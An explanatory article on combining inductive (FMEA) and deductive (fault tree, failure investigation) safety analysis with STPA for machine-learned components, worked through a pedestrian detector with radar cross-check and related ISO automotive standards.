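# Combining inductive and deductive safety analysis for machine-learned components

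## The two directions of safety analysis and what changes when a component is learned

Engineers use safety analysis to work out how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. A central term is "hazard", which means a state or behaviour of the whole system that can lead to harm. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), ties the word to behaviour "at the vehicle level" in its standard 21448. A car failing to brake when the driver presses the pedal is therefore a hazard, but a loose wire or a wrong number in a computer's memory is not.

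McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, date the discipline to around 1950, when space flight and some military projects created new risks. They describe its scientific core as modelling causal dependencies between faults and failures. An engineer can trace these dependencies in either direction. Forward analysis starts from a possible error or weakness of a component and follows its effects up to the system. Backward analysis starts from a hazard or an observed failure and looks for the causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg et al., 1981), a text for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls the forward direction inductive and the backward direction deductive. It explains that analysts use inductive methods to learn which system states are possible and deductive methods to learn how a given state can come about.

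### One brake sensor, two analyses

Imagine a car in which an electronic sensor measures how far the driver presses the brake pedal, and a controller turns the reading into braking force. One broken sensor could leave the car without brakes, so the designers fit two, A and B, to the same pedal. The controller compares the readings. If they differ, it uses the higher one and switches on a warning lamp.

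The standard forward method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The engineer lists the ways in which a part can fail, its failure modes, and fills in a table with the cause, the effect and a countermeasure for each. For sensor A, part of the table could look like this:

| Failure mode of sensor A | Possible cause | Effect on the car | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads zero while the driver presses the pedal | Broken wire | Brakes still work, through sensor B; the lamp lights | Repair after the warning |
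| Reads "fully pressed" while the pedal is free | Short circuit | The car brakes hard without any command | A third sensor and a majority vote |

Using the higher reading protects the driver against lost braking, but the second row shows that it also makes a short circuit trigger an emergency stop in moving traffic.

In fault tree analysis, the standard backward method, the engineer starts by assuming that a hazard has occurred. Here the driver presses the pedal and the car does not brake. The engineer puts that event at the top of a diagram, its immediate causes beneath it, and their causes beneath them. An OR joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND joins causes that must occur together. The car fails to brake if the controller fails, OR the brakes themselves fail, OR both sensors read zero. Both sensors read zero if A breaks AND B breaks. They also read zero if they share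 a power supply and it fails, and then the two readings agree, so no lamp lights. The table for sensor A has no row for a supply failure, so an engineer working forward would find it only by making a separate table for the supply. The tree does not include the unwanted emergency stop, which belongs to a different hazard and needs a different tree.

Engineers can also estimate failure probabilities for ordinary hardware. Vesely and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a one in a thousand probability of failure. If any failure of either amplifier brought the system down, the system's failure probability would be two in a thousand. But experience with such amplifiers suggests that the other amplifier covers for 90% of failures. Counting all the remaining failures as critical gives a probability of two in ten thousand. This lower estimate depends on past data for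 both the failure rate and the share of failures in each failure mode. Vesely and colleagues also warn against results such as 10⁻¹⁶, because the system will fail far more often than that "in a way not considered".

### What changes when the component is learned

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. A common example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images without written rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Developers collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the marks closely enough.

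The brake table was easy to fill in because a brake sensor has a data sheet, and a reading outside the permitted tolerance is a failure. The analyst has no such specification for a learned component. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists the use of training data in place of a detailed specification among the specific problems of learned components, and considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input in all but trivial applications. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose to test. Someone has to decide which characteristics define a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the network is no longer required to detect them, and how many consecutive wrong outputs the car can tolerate. In practice, the developers set bounds on the network's behaviour that permit some wrong outputs on single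 images. The network's behaviour within those bounds depends on the training data, including their accidental gaps. If the training images contain no one in a wheelchair, the developers have in effect left wheelchair users out of the specification, and no document records the omission.

Every path in the brake example also began with something broken. A network can run exactly as its developers built it, on sound hardware, and still miss a pedestrian. ISO wrote standard 21448 for this situation, as a complement to the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit in specification or performance that can cause unsafe behaviour although nothing is broken. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on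 the highway. ISO concedes that such weaknesses could be classed as systematic faults, meaning design mistakes present in every copy of a product, but treats them separately because they call for different measures. Replacing the braking unit in the car that braked for the sign would not help, because a new unit with the same software would do the same.

These errors are systematic but look random from the outside. A fixed network normally produces the same output when given the same image, but on the road no image recurs exactly, and a detection can come and go between frames that look identical to a person. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues described the same pattern in conventional software in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They call most of the faults left in large programs "elusive" because engineers struggle to reproduce the rare and intricate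 combinations of internal state and outside requests that activate them. They also note that the resulting errors resemble those from passing physical disturbances.

An amplifier's failure rate is roughly a property of the amplifier, but a pedestrian detector's failure rate depends just as much on what passes in front of the camera. A detector that does well in June can do badly in December without having changed. Burton stresses that nobody knows the true distribution of critical situations on the road, so any measured rate is an approximation. Duplicating the detector does not help much. Two amplifiers break at different times, more or less independently, but two copies of one network that receive the same image will miss the same pedestrian. McDermid and colleagues call it a common mode failure when systems fail in the same way at the same time, for instance because they share a software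 design.

Finally, both methods need a system that can be divided into parts. Vesely and colleagues have the analyst set a "limit of resolution", the level below which the analysis does not go. For a probability calculation, that limit should fall at components for which failure data exist. Avižienis and colleagues likewise stop dividing a system when no one can discern a component's inner structure or needs to. A neural network's inner structure often includes millions of weights, and its developers can read every one. But they did not assign any weight or layer a function such as "find the legs", so an engineer cannot list its failure mode in the table. For most purposes, the analysis therefore treats the network as a single block. To explain why the network missed a pedestrian, an engineer has to look mostly at how it was developed and where the car was driving.

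### A camera, a neural network and a radar

Burton applies the causal analysis to a pedestrian recognition function for automated driving, where a comparison with other sensor data is used to catch missed pedestrians. The following example of such an analysis uses invented details.

A self-driving car travels through a city with a camera behind its windshield. A neural network draws a box around each pedestrian it detects in the camera images and gives each box a confidence score. A post-processing step compares the boxes with radar detections. Radar locates objects by reflected radio waves, so glare and darkness do not affect it, but it is poor at telling a person from a post. If the radar detects an object in the car's path where the network has drawn no box, the car slows down until the two agree. The operational design domain, meaning the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic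 in which the system is meant to work, is city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain.

Engineers sort the network's wrong outputs into error classes, and Burton also uses these classes to organise the forward analysis of the pedestrian function. A missed pedestrian is a false negative, and the hazard that can follow is that the car drives towards a person without braking. The network can also produce a false positive, such as a box around a shadow, which can make the car brake hard for no reason and endanger whoever is behind.

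### From a gap in the data to a hazard

Burton adapts a much older model by Avižienis and colleagues to explain how a car can fail to brake because nobody collected a certain image. The model uses three terms. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the brake example, the broken wire is a fault, the false zero in the controller is an error, and any resulting loss of braking is a failure. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors have no effect outside the system. The same terms apply at each level of a system, because a component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it.

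Burton keeps this structure and uses it to describe what can go wrong in training. The table traces one example through the pedestrian detector and gives the closest older term for each link.

| Link in the chain | In the pedestrian detector | Closest term in Avižienis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause: a limit in the training data or the model's design | The developers recorded almost no pedestrians in front of a low sun | Cause of a fault |
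| Functional insufficiency | The network is unreliable on dark figures with washed-out outlines | Dormant fault |
| Triggering condition: a circumstance in the environment that turns the insufficiency into an error | On a winter afternoon the car turns west, and a man steps off the kerb against the light | Activation |
| Output error | The network draws no box around the man in a long run of images | Error |
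| Failed compensation | The man stands beside a parked van, and the radar does not separate the two | Propagation of the error |
| Hazard | The car keeps its speed and heads for the man | Failure |

None of these steps is inevitable. The network may handle backlit figures correctly because the data contains similar images. The insufficiency may have no effect all summer. If a box is missing from one image but present in the next, the delay is a fraction of a second. The hazard also doesn't always lead to harm, since the man may jump back.

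ISO distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point one, which does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. The network's weakness in low sun is multiple-point if the radar provides a working cross-check, but it would become single-point if the radar were removed, even though the network itself would be unchanged. Testers therefore cannot judge how much a weakness matters from the network's accuracy alone, because that also depends on the rest of the car.

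The chain also shows where engineers can intervene. A design-time measure is a change made before release to reduce errors, such as new training images of people with the sun behind them or a different network architecture. An operation-time measure, such as the radar cross-check, catches or limits errors while the system runs. Engineers express its strength as diagnostic coverage, the share of errors of a given class that it catches. Burton adds that exacerbating factors can make either type of measure less effective. For example, some training data may be unobtainable, and an output no one can explain is hard to check.

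In 2022 Burton urged the committees drafting standards for machine learning to refer to a causal model of this kind. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a preliminary specification numbered 8800, proposed one for functional insufficiencies in AI systems, as a basis for deriving safety requirements and measures. The vocabulary may still change, because ISO plans a full standard under the same number, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, and its first part, which covers definitions and concepts, was still at an early stage of drafting in October 2026.

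### Safe enough, and how to tell

Some errors will always remain, so developers have to set an acceptance criterion, which is the level of remaining risk at or below which the system counts as safe enough. ISO allows both numerical and qualitative criteria. A developer might use traffic statistics to derive a tolerable accident rate per kilometre. For a lane-keeping assistant that sometimes steers when it should not, the developer might compare the unwanted push to a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle.

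Burton states the criterion for the pedestrian function at the level of the detector. Within any sequence of a certain number of images, the function must correctly detect every pedestrian in the critical range, with a detection rate and positional accuracy sufficient to avoid collisions. The values depend on the car and its use. Because the criterion covers a sequence, missing a pedestrian in one image does not by itself violate it.

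No one can observe the risk on the road before release, so developers also set validation targets, which are measurable values they use to argue that the acceptance criterion is met. ISO's example is an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour, and the standard notes that one criterion may require several targets. For the pedestrian detector, one target might limit the share of people missed in test images with low sun, and another might set a minimum diagnostic coverage for the radar. Developers must still argue from meeting these targets to meeting the criterion. Burton also writes this step out in formulas, and its nature is one reason why the words "inductive" and "deductive" cause confusion.

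### Three meanings of "inductive" and "deductive"

Vesely and colleagues use "inductive" and "deductive" to describe the direction of an analysis. FMEA is inductive because the analyst works from a single fault to its effect on the system, while fault tree analysis is deductive because the analyst works from a system failure back to particular causes. McDermid and colleagues call these directions bottom-up and top-down, respectively.

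Burton uses "inductive" in this sense, for analyses similar to FMEA. The "deductive" analysis in Burton's paper, however, is failure investigation, which studies specific failures found during validation to identify their causes and prevent a repetition. Calling this deductive has precedent, since Vesely and colleagues regard accident investigations as typical deductive analyses and cite the sinking of the Titanic. But it differs from drawing a fault tree, which starts from an assumed hazard and should include every way the hazard could arise, even ways that never will. An investigator starts from a failure that happened, such as the network missing a man one afternoon, and looks for its cause, perhaps with the images and radar log on file.

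Logicians use the terms in another sense: an inference is deductive if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true, and inductive if the conclusion goes beyond the premises, however strongly they support it. Every safety argument from samples is inductive in this sense, whichever direction the engineers worked in. A component that misses no pedestrians in a million test images may still miss one in the next. Burton says this explicitly and wants the evidence to make the remaining "leap of faith" as small as possible.

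The engineering and logical senses of "inductive" can conflict. Tracing the broken brake wire forward to the warning lamp is an inductive analysis in the handbook's terms, but logically it is close to a deduction because the controller's program fixes every step. Engineers mostly can't work through a learned component this way, and they usually find out what the network does with backlit figures by testing it on a sample of them.

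Strictly speaking, an investigator who names the cause of an observed failure is making an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. Suppose a car failed to detect a woman at a crossing late on a December afternoon. The cause could be the low sun, her long grey coat, the pushchair that hid her legs, a smear on the windshield, or training images with wrong labels. The record fits all of these, and the true cause may not be on the list. Vesely and colleagues compare the backward analyst to Sherlock Holmes, who also reconstructs events from traces that would fit more than one story. The definition of a fault as an adjudged or hypothesised cause allows for this uncertainty.

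An investigator can narrow down the cause by changing one circumstance at a time. If the network still misses the woman under an overcast sky, with the crossing, coat and pushchair unchanged, then low sun was not necessary for the error, and retraining on backlit images alone may not remove it.

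## When each analysis is needed

Failure investigation, such as varying the coat or the weather, requires a network to run and a failure to reproduce. Developers have neither early in a project, but they already have to decide which streets to film and whether the car needs a radar. They can start forward analysis and fault trees then because these need only a description of the system. Both methods are limited to what the analysts can think of. Failure investigation can reveal causes that nobody thought of, but only if a test or a drive happens to provoke the failure.

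Burton concludes that developers need both inductive and deductive analysis to understand what affects the component's safety and to build up enough measures to meet the acceptance criteria. The paper supports this with a causal argument and a worked table for pedestrian detection, but does not compare projects that used one method with projects that used both. A thought experiment in which three teams each develop the pedestrian detector with a single method can partly fill that gap.

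### Three teams with one method each

The first team works only forward, with an FMEA table. Before any filming, its members list low sun, rain, darkness and hidden legs as possible problems, and order images of each. But suppose that nearly everyone in the training images stands near a kerb, and the network learns to rely on it. On a street where workers have torn up the pavement, the network misses people in plain view. The table has no row for a missing kerb, because people don't need a kerb to recognise a pedestrian. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US report on engineering with learned components, describes a real system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. FMEA can miss such problems because it covers only the systems, processes and functions that the analysts know about at the time, according to VDA's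 *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association.

The first team also considers one failure per row. In the network's row, the network may miss a pedestrian, but the radar then makes the car slow down. In the radar's row, the radar may not separate a person from a parked van, but the camera still picks out the person. Each row looks tolerable on its own. However, a man standing beside a van with the sun behind him causes both failures at once, and a fault tree would have shown them together under an AND gate.

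The second team only investigates failures. It has nothing to investigate until it has a trained network, and by then it has paid for the images. Its test drives run from April to September, so the car never encounters a low winter sun. More driving only slowly reduces the chance of missing a triggering condition. If a condition arises on average once in 100,000 km, and occurrences are independent, the probability of not encountering it in *d* kilometres is e^(−*d*/100,000). That is about 61% for 50,000 km of testing and still 5% for 300,000 km. If the team investigates only the drives on which the car misbehaved, it also overlooks errors that another part of the car compensated for, such as pedestrians whom the network missed but the radar detected.

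The third team draws only fault trees. Its tree for "the car drives towards a pedestrian without braking" shows which combinations of failures matter. One branch ends at "the network draws no box", but the tree doesn't show when that happens. The tree also covers only the hazard at its top. Suppose the network mistakes a life-size figure on a poster for a pedestrian about to cross, and the car stops on a tram track to let him pass. The team never named "the car stands still in a dangerous place" as a hazard, so it has no tree for it. An analyst working forward from a false detection would find this hazard by asking what the car does next. VDA recommends combining fault trees with a forward method, event trees, which start from one event and branch on whether each protective barrier works.

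Using all the methods does not guarantee full coverage, because the same people will bring the same blind spots to each. The National Academies want the team that verifies and validates a system to be separate from the teams that specify and build it, and to write its own requirements for test data. They also suggest that several teams develop requirements independently, and treat agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Similarly, one group could fill in the table and another draw the tree before either sees the other's work. Some gaps would still remain. The National Academies find that the validity of a learned component rests partly on assumptions that no one can check before deployment, such as the assumption that the training data vary in all the ways that new situations will.

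### Which analysis at which stage

VDA divides a product's life into concept, design, implementation and testing, and maintenance, and uses findings from later phases to revise earlier ones. A learned component adds data collection and retraining. The table shows how the argument for pairing inductive and deductive analysis applies to each stage of the pedestrian detector's development.

| Stage | Analysis needed | Input | Output | Sign that the team skipped it |
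| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | Fault trees for the named hazards; forward analysis of each error class | Description of the function, its operational design domain and its hazards | Combinations of errors that matter; further hazards; first safety requirements | The requirement still reads "detect pedestrians", with no distance or limit on consecutive misses |
| Data collection | Forward analysis from gaps in the data to errors | Error classes and suspected triggering conditions | List of the conditions that the training and test images must contain | The team knows how many images it has, but not how many show people against a low sun |
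| After training | Forward analysis with measured error rates; fault trees brought up to date | Trained network and test results for each condition | Ranked insufficiencies; choice of design-time and operation-time measures | The only result is one overall accuracy figure |
| After validation failures | Failure investigation | Images, radar log and software version for each failure | Probable causes; new rows in the table and new branches in the tree | Failed images go straight into the training set and nobody records a cause |
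| After retraining | Forward analysis of the change; check on earlier causes | Old and new networks, run on the same tests | Errors that disappeared and errors that are new | The team reruns only the cases that failed before |
| In operation | Failure investigation, followed by a review of the table and trees | Incidents, near misses and changes in traffic or surroundings | New triggering conditions; limits on use; requests for data | The table has the same rows as on the day of release |

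Sources differ on when this work should begin. Burton describes the evidence as if safety activities started with a trained model that already performs reasonably well, but also calls the order somewhat arbitrary. VDA wants risk analysis from the concept phase onwards. For a pedestrian detector, the earlier start seems clearly better because the training images stand in for a specification. The National Academies want designers to specify the amount and properties of the training data for each scenario during the requirements phase, typically using some exploratory data collection and training. A team that notices a lack of backlit pedestrians at that point can add them to the filming plan, but one that notices only after the main data collection may have to wait until the next winter to film them.

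Retraining calls for a new analysis because it can change weights throughout the network. Teams are probably most tempted to skip the analysis at this point, since the new network was meant to be an improvement. The National Academies note that learning methods tend to reduce errors on common cases by allowing more on rare ones. Adding images of backlit pedestrians could therefore make the network worse at detecting wheelchair users, and a team that reran only the low-sun cases would see those succeed and miss the new errors.

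The National Academies regard the last stage as a requirement for systems that will keep encountering new things. They call for an "outer loop" in which the system detects novelties and its developers collect data on them and retrain it. For example, a new type of electric scooter could appear on the streets a year after the system's release, and no analysis from the concept stage would have included it.

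### What ISO asks for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and sorts hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Developers derive the level from the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation and how well people can control it. The standard's tables rate methods for each level. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains the ratings: "++" means highly recommended, "+" recommended, and "o" no recommendation for or against.

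According to *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), ISO 26262 recommends or requires, depending on the level, a combination of inductive and deductive safety analyses, which complement each other and so increase coverage. In VDA's project sequence, the team carries out an inductive analysis, an FMEA of the system design, for every safety-related system. At levels B, C and D, it adds a deductive analysis, a fault tree for the system, as well as a safety analysis of the software. VDA's flow chart puts the B in brackets, which suggests a weaker demand at that level.

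A team could follow this sequence at level D without ever discussing low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4* (2018) has a subclause on safety analyses of the system, but the standard's scope excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. It therefore excludes the case where a network misses a man backlit by low sun while its hardware is working properly.

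ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. Clause 7 describes how to identify and evaluate potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. It treats planning algorithms separately from sensors and actuators, and it includes foreseeable misuse. Developers also estimate whether the system's response to a triggering condition is acceptable. VDA points out that the standard applies even to functions without an integrity level, so teams still need to do this work when the ASIL is low.

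Later clauses of ISO 21448 cover the evaluation of known and unknown scenarios separately. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the underlying scheme, which sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The scheme fits well with the argument for pairing. Tables and fault trees deal with hazardous scenarios that the team already knows. Testing and failure investigation reveal unknown ones, which the team can then add to the tables and trees.

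Clause 13 of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification for AI systems in cars, covers safety analysis. It has one subclause on analysis techniques and another on analysis based on test results, so learning from failed tests counts as safety analysis, though a software team might treat it as routine debugging. The specification also has a subclause on safety analysis of the dataset, and its clause on operation covers field data and retraining.

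ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, in addition to the full standard that is to follow specification 8800. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from a testing and certification company, predicted a release no earlier than 2027, with updates for AI. The rules on safety analyses are in Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which ISO marked for revision in July 2024. The new version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, was still a working draft in March 2026. Part 8, on supporting processes, is further along. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* on 14 October 2026. That draft's scope still excludes nominal performance, so developers will probably have to keep using ISO 21448 and specification 8800 for errors that occur when nothing is broken.

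### The objection that these methods belong to hardware

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed both methods for physical parts that fail at random and have known functions and measured failure rates. Software fails systematically because of flaws in its design. For example, if two threads of a program can access the same variable at the wrong moment, only a design change removes the flaw. Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and thinks the attempt would not uncover such flaws. Learned components add a further problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. FMEA also concentrates on individual parts, so it misses failures that arise from interactions between them.

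Khlaaf would start from a risk assessment of the whole system, in which FMEA is at most a step for finding defects in components. Part of Khlaaf's objection concerns general-purpose models with no defined conditions of use, and Khlaaf proposes giving them an operational design domain. The pedestrian detector already has an operational design domain, but the rest of the objection applies to it.

The usual response is to keep the methods and change the events in them. The analyst replaces "the sensor breaks" with "the network is unreliable on dark figures with washed-out outlines" and pairs this insufficiency with the triggering condition "the car faces a low sun". Burton builds the pedestrian table this way, with insufficiencies as the failure modes. For software in general, VDA similarly advises analysts to look for logical failures, such as incomplete requirements, instead of physical ones.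 It rates FMEA as suitable for software and fault trees as applicable to a limited extent.

This reply works well as long as the analysis doesn't need probabilities. An AND gate in a fault tree works the same way whether the events beneath it result from chance or from a design flaw. Car makers have also used the methods for systematic failures. Part 4 of ISO 26262 puts safety analyses under the same heading as the avoidance of systematic failures, and covers random hardware failures in a separate subclause.

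The reply only partly works for probabilities. Chance still enters through the traffic, since nobody can predict when a pedestrian will step off the kerb in front of a low sun. Suppose the car meets a backlit pedestrian once every 1,000 km, and in tests the network misses 2% of them for long enough to matter. We would then expect one such error every 50,000 km. This calculation is legitimate, but the 2% holds only for encounters like those in the test, and only until the network is retrained, so Khlaaf's warning still applies to anyone who treats the result as a fixed property of the component. VDA is stricter and advises against calculating probabilities for software in fault trees, because reliable statistics are usually unavailable.

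Changing the events also does not reveal what the network has learned. An analyst can list only the insufficiencies they know about, so the new table would omit the reliance on kerbs, as the old one did. This part of Khlaaf's objection is more a reason to add failure investigation than to abandon FMEA.

The point about interactions is the hardest to answer. Suppose the network draws a box around a woman in two images out of every three, which its requirements allow. The planning software brakes fully only after five consecutive images with a box, to avoid stopping for shadows. When the box disappears, the radar cross-check makes the car slow down, and when the box returns, the two sensors agree and the car stops slowing down. The car slows on and off all the way to the crossing but never brakes fully. Each part meets its own specification, so an engineer who checks them one at a time could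 easily find nothing to enter in the table.

### STPA and how it fits with the other methods

Critics of component-level methods often prefer system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson. Khlaaf lists it among the techniques engineers need to analyse emergent behaviour. STPA treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen because a controller gives an unsafe command, even if every part works as designed.

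VDA describes four steps. The analysts first define the losses and hazards to avoid, such as the car hitting a person. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and which feedback comes back. In the self-driving car, the planning software commands the brakes, and its feedback includes the network's boxes and the radar detections. In the third step, the analysts go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. For the command to brake, the answers could look like this:

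| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the command to brake |
| --- | --- |
| The controller does not give it when necessary | The planner gives no command while a person is in the car's path |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or too strongly | The planner waits for five consecutive boxes and brakes too late |
| The controller gives it when unnecessary | The planner brakes hard for a shadow |
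| The controller gives it under the wrong conditions | The planner stops the car on a tram track |

In the fourth step, the analysts write a requirement to prevent each unsafe command. For the woman at the crossing, the requirement could be that once the car has begun to slow for an object, it must keep slowing until both sensors have shown a clear path for a full second. The analysts can write this without knowing why the box flickers. According to VDA, one strength of STPA is that it works even when the root causes are unknown, which makes it useful at the concept stage, before the network exists.

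STPA also has drawbacks. VDA notes that it requires a detailed understanding of the system and its control logic, and that documenting it takes much longer than with the classical methods. STPA doesn't rank risks, so a team that wants a ranking has to add FMEA, for instance to calculate a risk priority number, which is the product of scores for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect.

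The methods fit together fairly naturally. An unsafe command from STPA can serve as the top event of a fault tree, and "no command to brake while a person is in the path" is a more precise starting point than "the car hits someone". Analysts working forward can also check the effects of each error class against STPA's list of unsafe commands. Forward analysis and failure investigation supply the causes inside the learned component. The STPA diagram shows the network as a box with an arrow carrying pedestrian positions to the planner. From this, analysts can see that wrong positions would be dangerous, but not that the network gets them wrong in low sun or where there is no kerb.

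The combination is harder to apply when the network does more of the driving. *UniSTPA* (2025) notes that studies of STPA in automated driving have mostly dealt with specific modules of conventional systems, and proposes a framework for end-to-end systems, in which one learned model goes from sensor data to driving decisions. Such a car may have no separate "pedestrian detected" signal between perception and planning for analysts to examine.

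## Working forward from possible errors to hazards

An analyst filling in an FMEA for the pedestrian detector asks what the car will do in response to each wrong output the network could give. In six steps, the analyst defines the function and its context, lists the kinds of wrong output, traces each one to its effect on the car, identifies the insufficiency behind it and the cause of that insufficiency, chooses measures, and attaches a metric to each measure. Khlaaf's criticism that FMEA targets only component-level defects applies to any table that stops at the network's output.

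### From the function to the effect on the car

Defining the function partly means deciding what to leave out. A worked example from BSI, the British standards body, for a network that identifies traffic signs covers only errors from functional insufficiencies. It assumes that someone else deals with hardware failures and with faults in the computer that runs the network. The list of hazards also comes from elsewhere. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), specification 8800, leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

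Burton writes the function as a contract in which the output must satisfy certain guarantees whenever the inputs satisfy certain assumptions. For the pedestrian detector, the assumptions could be a speed of up to 50 km/h, a clean windshield and 20 camera images per second. The guarantee could be that the detector draws a box around every person within 40 m who is at least a quarter visible, in at least four of any five consecutive images. The analyst needs such numbers early to judge whether a box is late or misplaced.

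To list the wrong outputs, analysts borrow a technique from the chemical industry, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Engineers there took each flow through a pipe and combined its attributes, such as pressure, with guide words such as "more" and "less", to prompt themselves to think of deviations. ISO/IEC technical report 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests the same technique for finding failure modes in machine learning. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapt it to cameras and neural networks. They begin at the level of the vehicle with three prompts: omission (the function is absent when needed), commission (it acts when it should not) and incorrect (it acts wrongly). A detector needs a somewhat finer list:

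| Guide word | Wrong output | Possible effect on the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed | No box around a person in a long run of images | The car keeps its speed towards the person |
| False | A box around a shadow | The car brakes hard and the driver behind may hit it |
| Late | The first box appears half a second after the person comes into view | The car starts to brake 7 m further on |
| Misplaced | The box ends at the knees instead of the feet | Software that judges distance from the feet places the person too far away |
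| Flickering | The box comes and goes | The planner never counts enough consecutive boxes to brake fully |
| Mislabelled | A cyclist gets the label "pedestrian" | The planner expects walking pace and misjudges where the cyclist will be |

The last row matters only if the network also labels other road users. Molloy and McDermid note that this kind of misclassification led to a wrong prediction of movement and was one factor in the investigation of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

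Filling in the right-hand column takes knowledge of the whole car, which the people who trained the network may not have. Molloy and McDermid stress that the planning software has to treat the perception system's picture of the world as true because it has nothing else to check that picture against. When the picture differs significantly from reality, they call this a "hazardous internal system state". The difference must be significant because the picture always lags a little and is never exact.

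The acceptable lag depends on the situation. Suppose the car drives at 50 km/h, needs half a second to respond to a box and then brakes at 6 m/s². It stops in about 23 m. If the box comes half a second late, the car stops in about 30 m. That delay is harmless if the person first appears 40 m ahead, but if they appear 25 m ahead, the car would hit them at about 28 km/h. The analyst should therefore split "late" into at least two rows, or state the distance in the row, because the same error could be harmless or fatal depending on the distance.

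### From the error to a measure and a metric

The remaining columns record the error's cause and what the team will do about it. Finding the cause is a short backward step in a forward method, but FMEA has always included it, as in the brake table's column for causes.

In the late-box example, a child walks out between two parked cars, and the network draws no box until most of the body is in view. The insufficiency is that the network does not reliably detect partly hidden people. One possible cause is that annotators were told to mark only people who were at least half visible, so the network learned from the training images to ignore the rest, even though the guarantee covers anyone who is at least a quarter visible.

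One design-time measure is therefore to relabel the images with the lower limit and retrain the network. Its metric could be the number of images between the first in which a quarter of the body is visible and the first with a box, measured on held-out test sequences. An operation-time measure could be to slow down beside rows of parked cars. Its metric would be the share of late detections after which the car can still stop in time. The row is useful because both metrics can show that a measure has failed. If the relabelled network still produces no box until the whole body is visible, the cause lay elsewhere or there was more than one.

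### Burton's table for a pedestrian detector

Burton's 2022 paper contains a six-row excerpt from such an analysis. The version below merges some columns, and "N/A" appears in the original.

| Error class | Insufficiency and cause | Design-time measure (metric) | Operation-time measure (metric) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect classification | Poor generalisation, from underspecification and limits of human oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of the operational design domain) | N/A |
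| Incorrect classification | Unreliable confidence scores, from uncalibrated outputs | Temperature scaling (remaining error rate, remaining accuracy rate) | N/A |
| False negative | Lack of robustness to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training (robustness to altered images) | Robustness certificates (strength of change they cover) |
| False negative | Poor generalisation, from underspecification and limits of human oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of the operational design domain) | Comparison with other sensor data (diagnostic coverage) |
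| False positive | Spurious correlations in the training data | Work on the training set (separation of concepts) | Plausibility checks (diagnostic coverage) |
| False positive | Poor generalisation, from a shift in the inputs | N/A | Out-of-distribution detection (diagnostic coverage) |

In the row on classification and generalisation, the network confuses kinds of objects because nobody fully specified those kinds and people cannot check enough of the network's outputs. The remedy is a training set that covers the operational design domain evenly. Nothing catches the error on the road, and the running example suggests why. If the network labels a standing man as a post, the radar confirms only that something is there, so the two sensors' results do not conflict.

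The row on confidence scores covers networks whose scores are too high. By Burton's standard, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen on separate data, before they are converted into confidence scores. This doesn't change which label ranks first, so it reduces no errors by itself. It helps only if a later component in the car uses the score, for instance to ignore detections below a threshold. The two metrics then count the wrong and right outputs that pass the threshold.

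The robustness row covers pedestrians that the network misses after tiny changes to the image, such as sensor noise. In adversarial training, developers alter images to make the network fail, then train it on those images. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the output. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, scaling such guarantees to large networks remains a challenge, so a developer of a full-size detector may find this cell of the table harder to fill than it looks.

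The other false-negative row has the same insufficiency, cause and design-time measure as the first row, but adds a cross-check against other sensors (in the running example, the radar).

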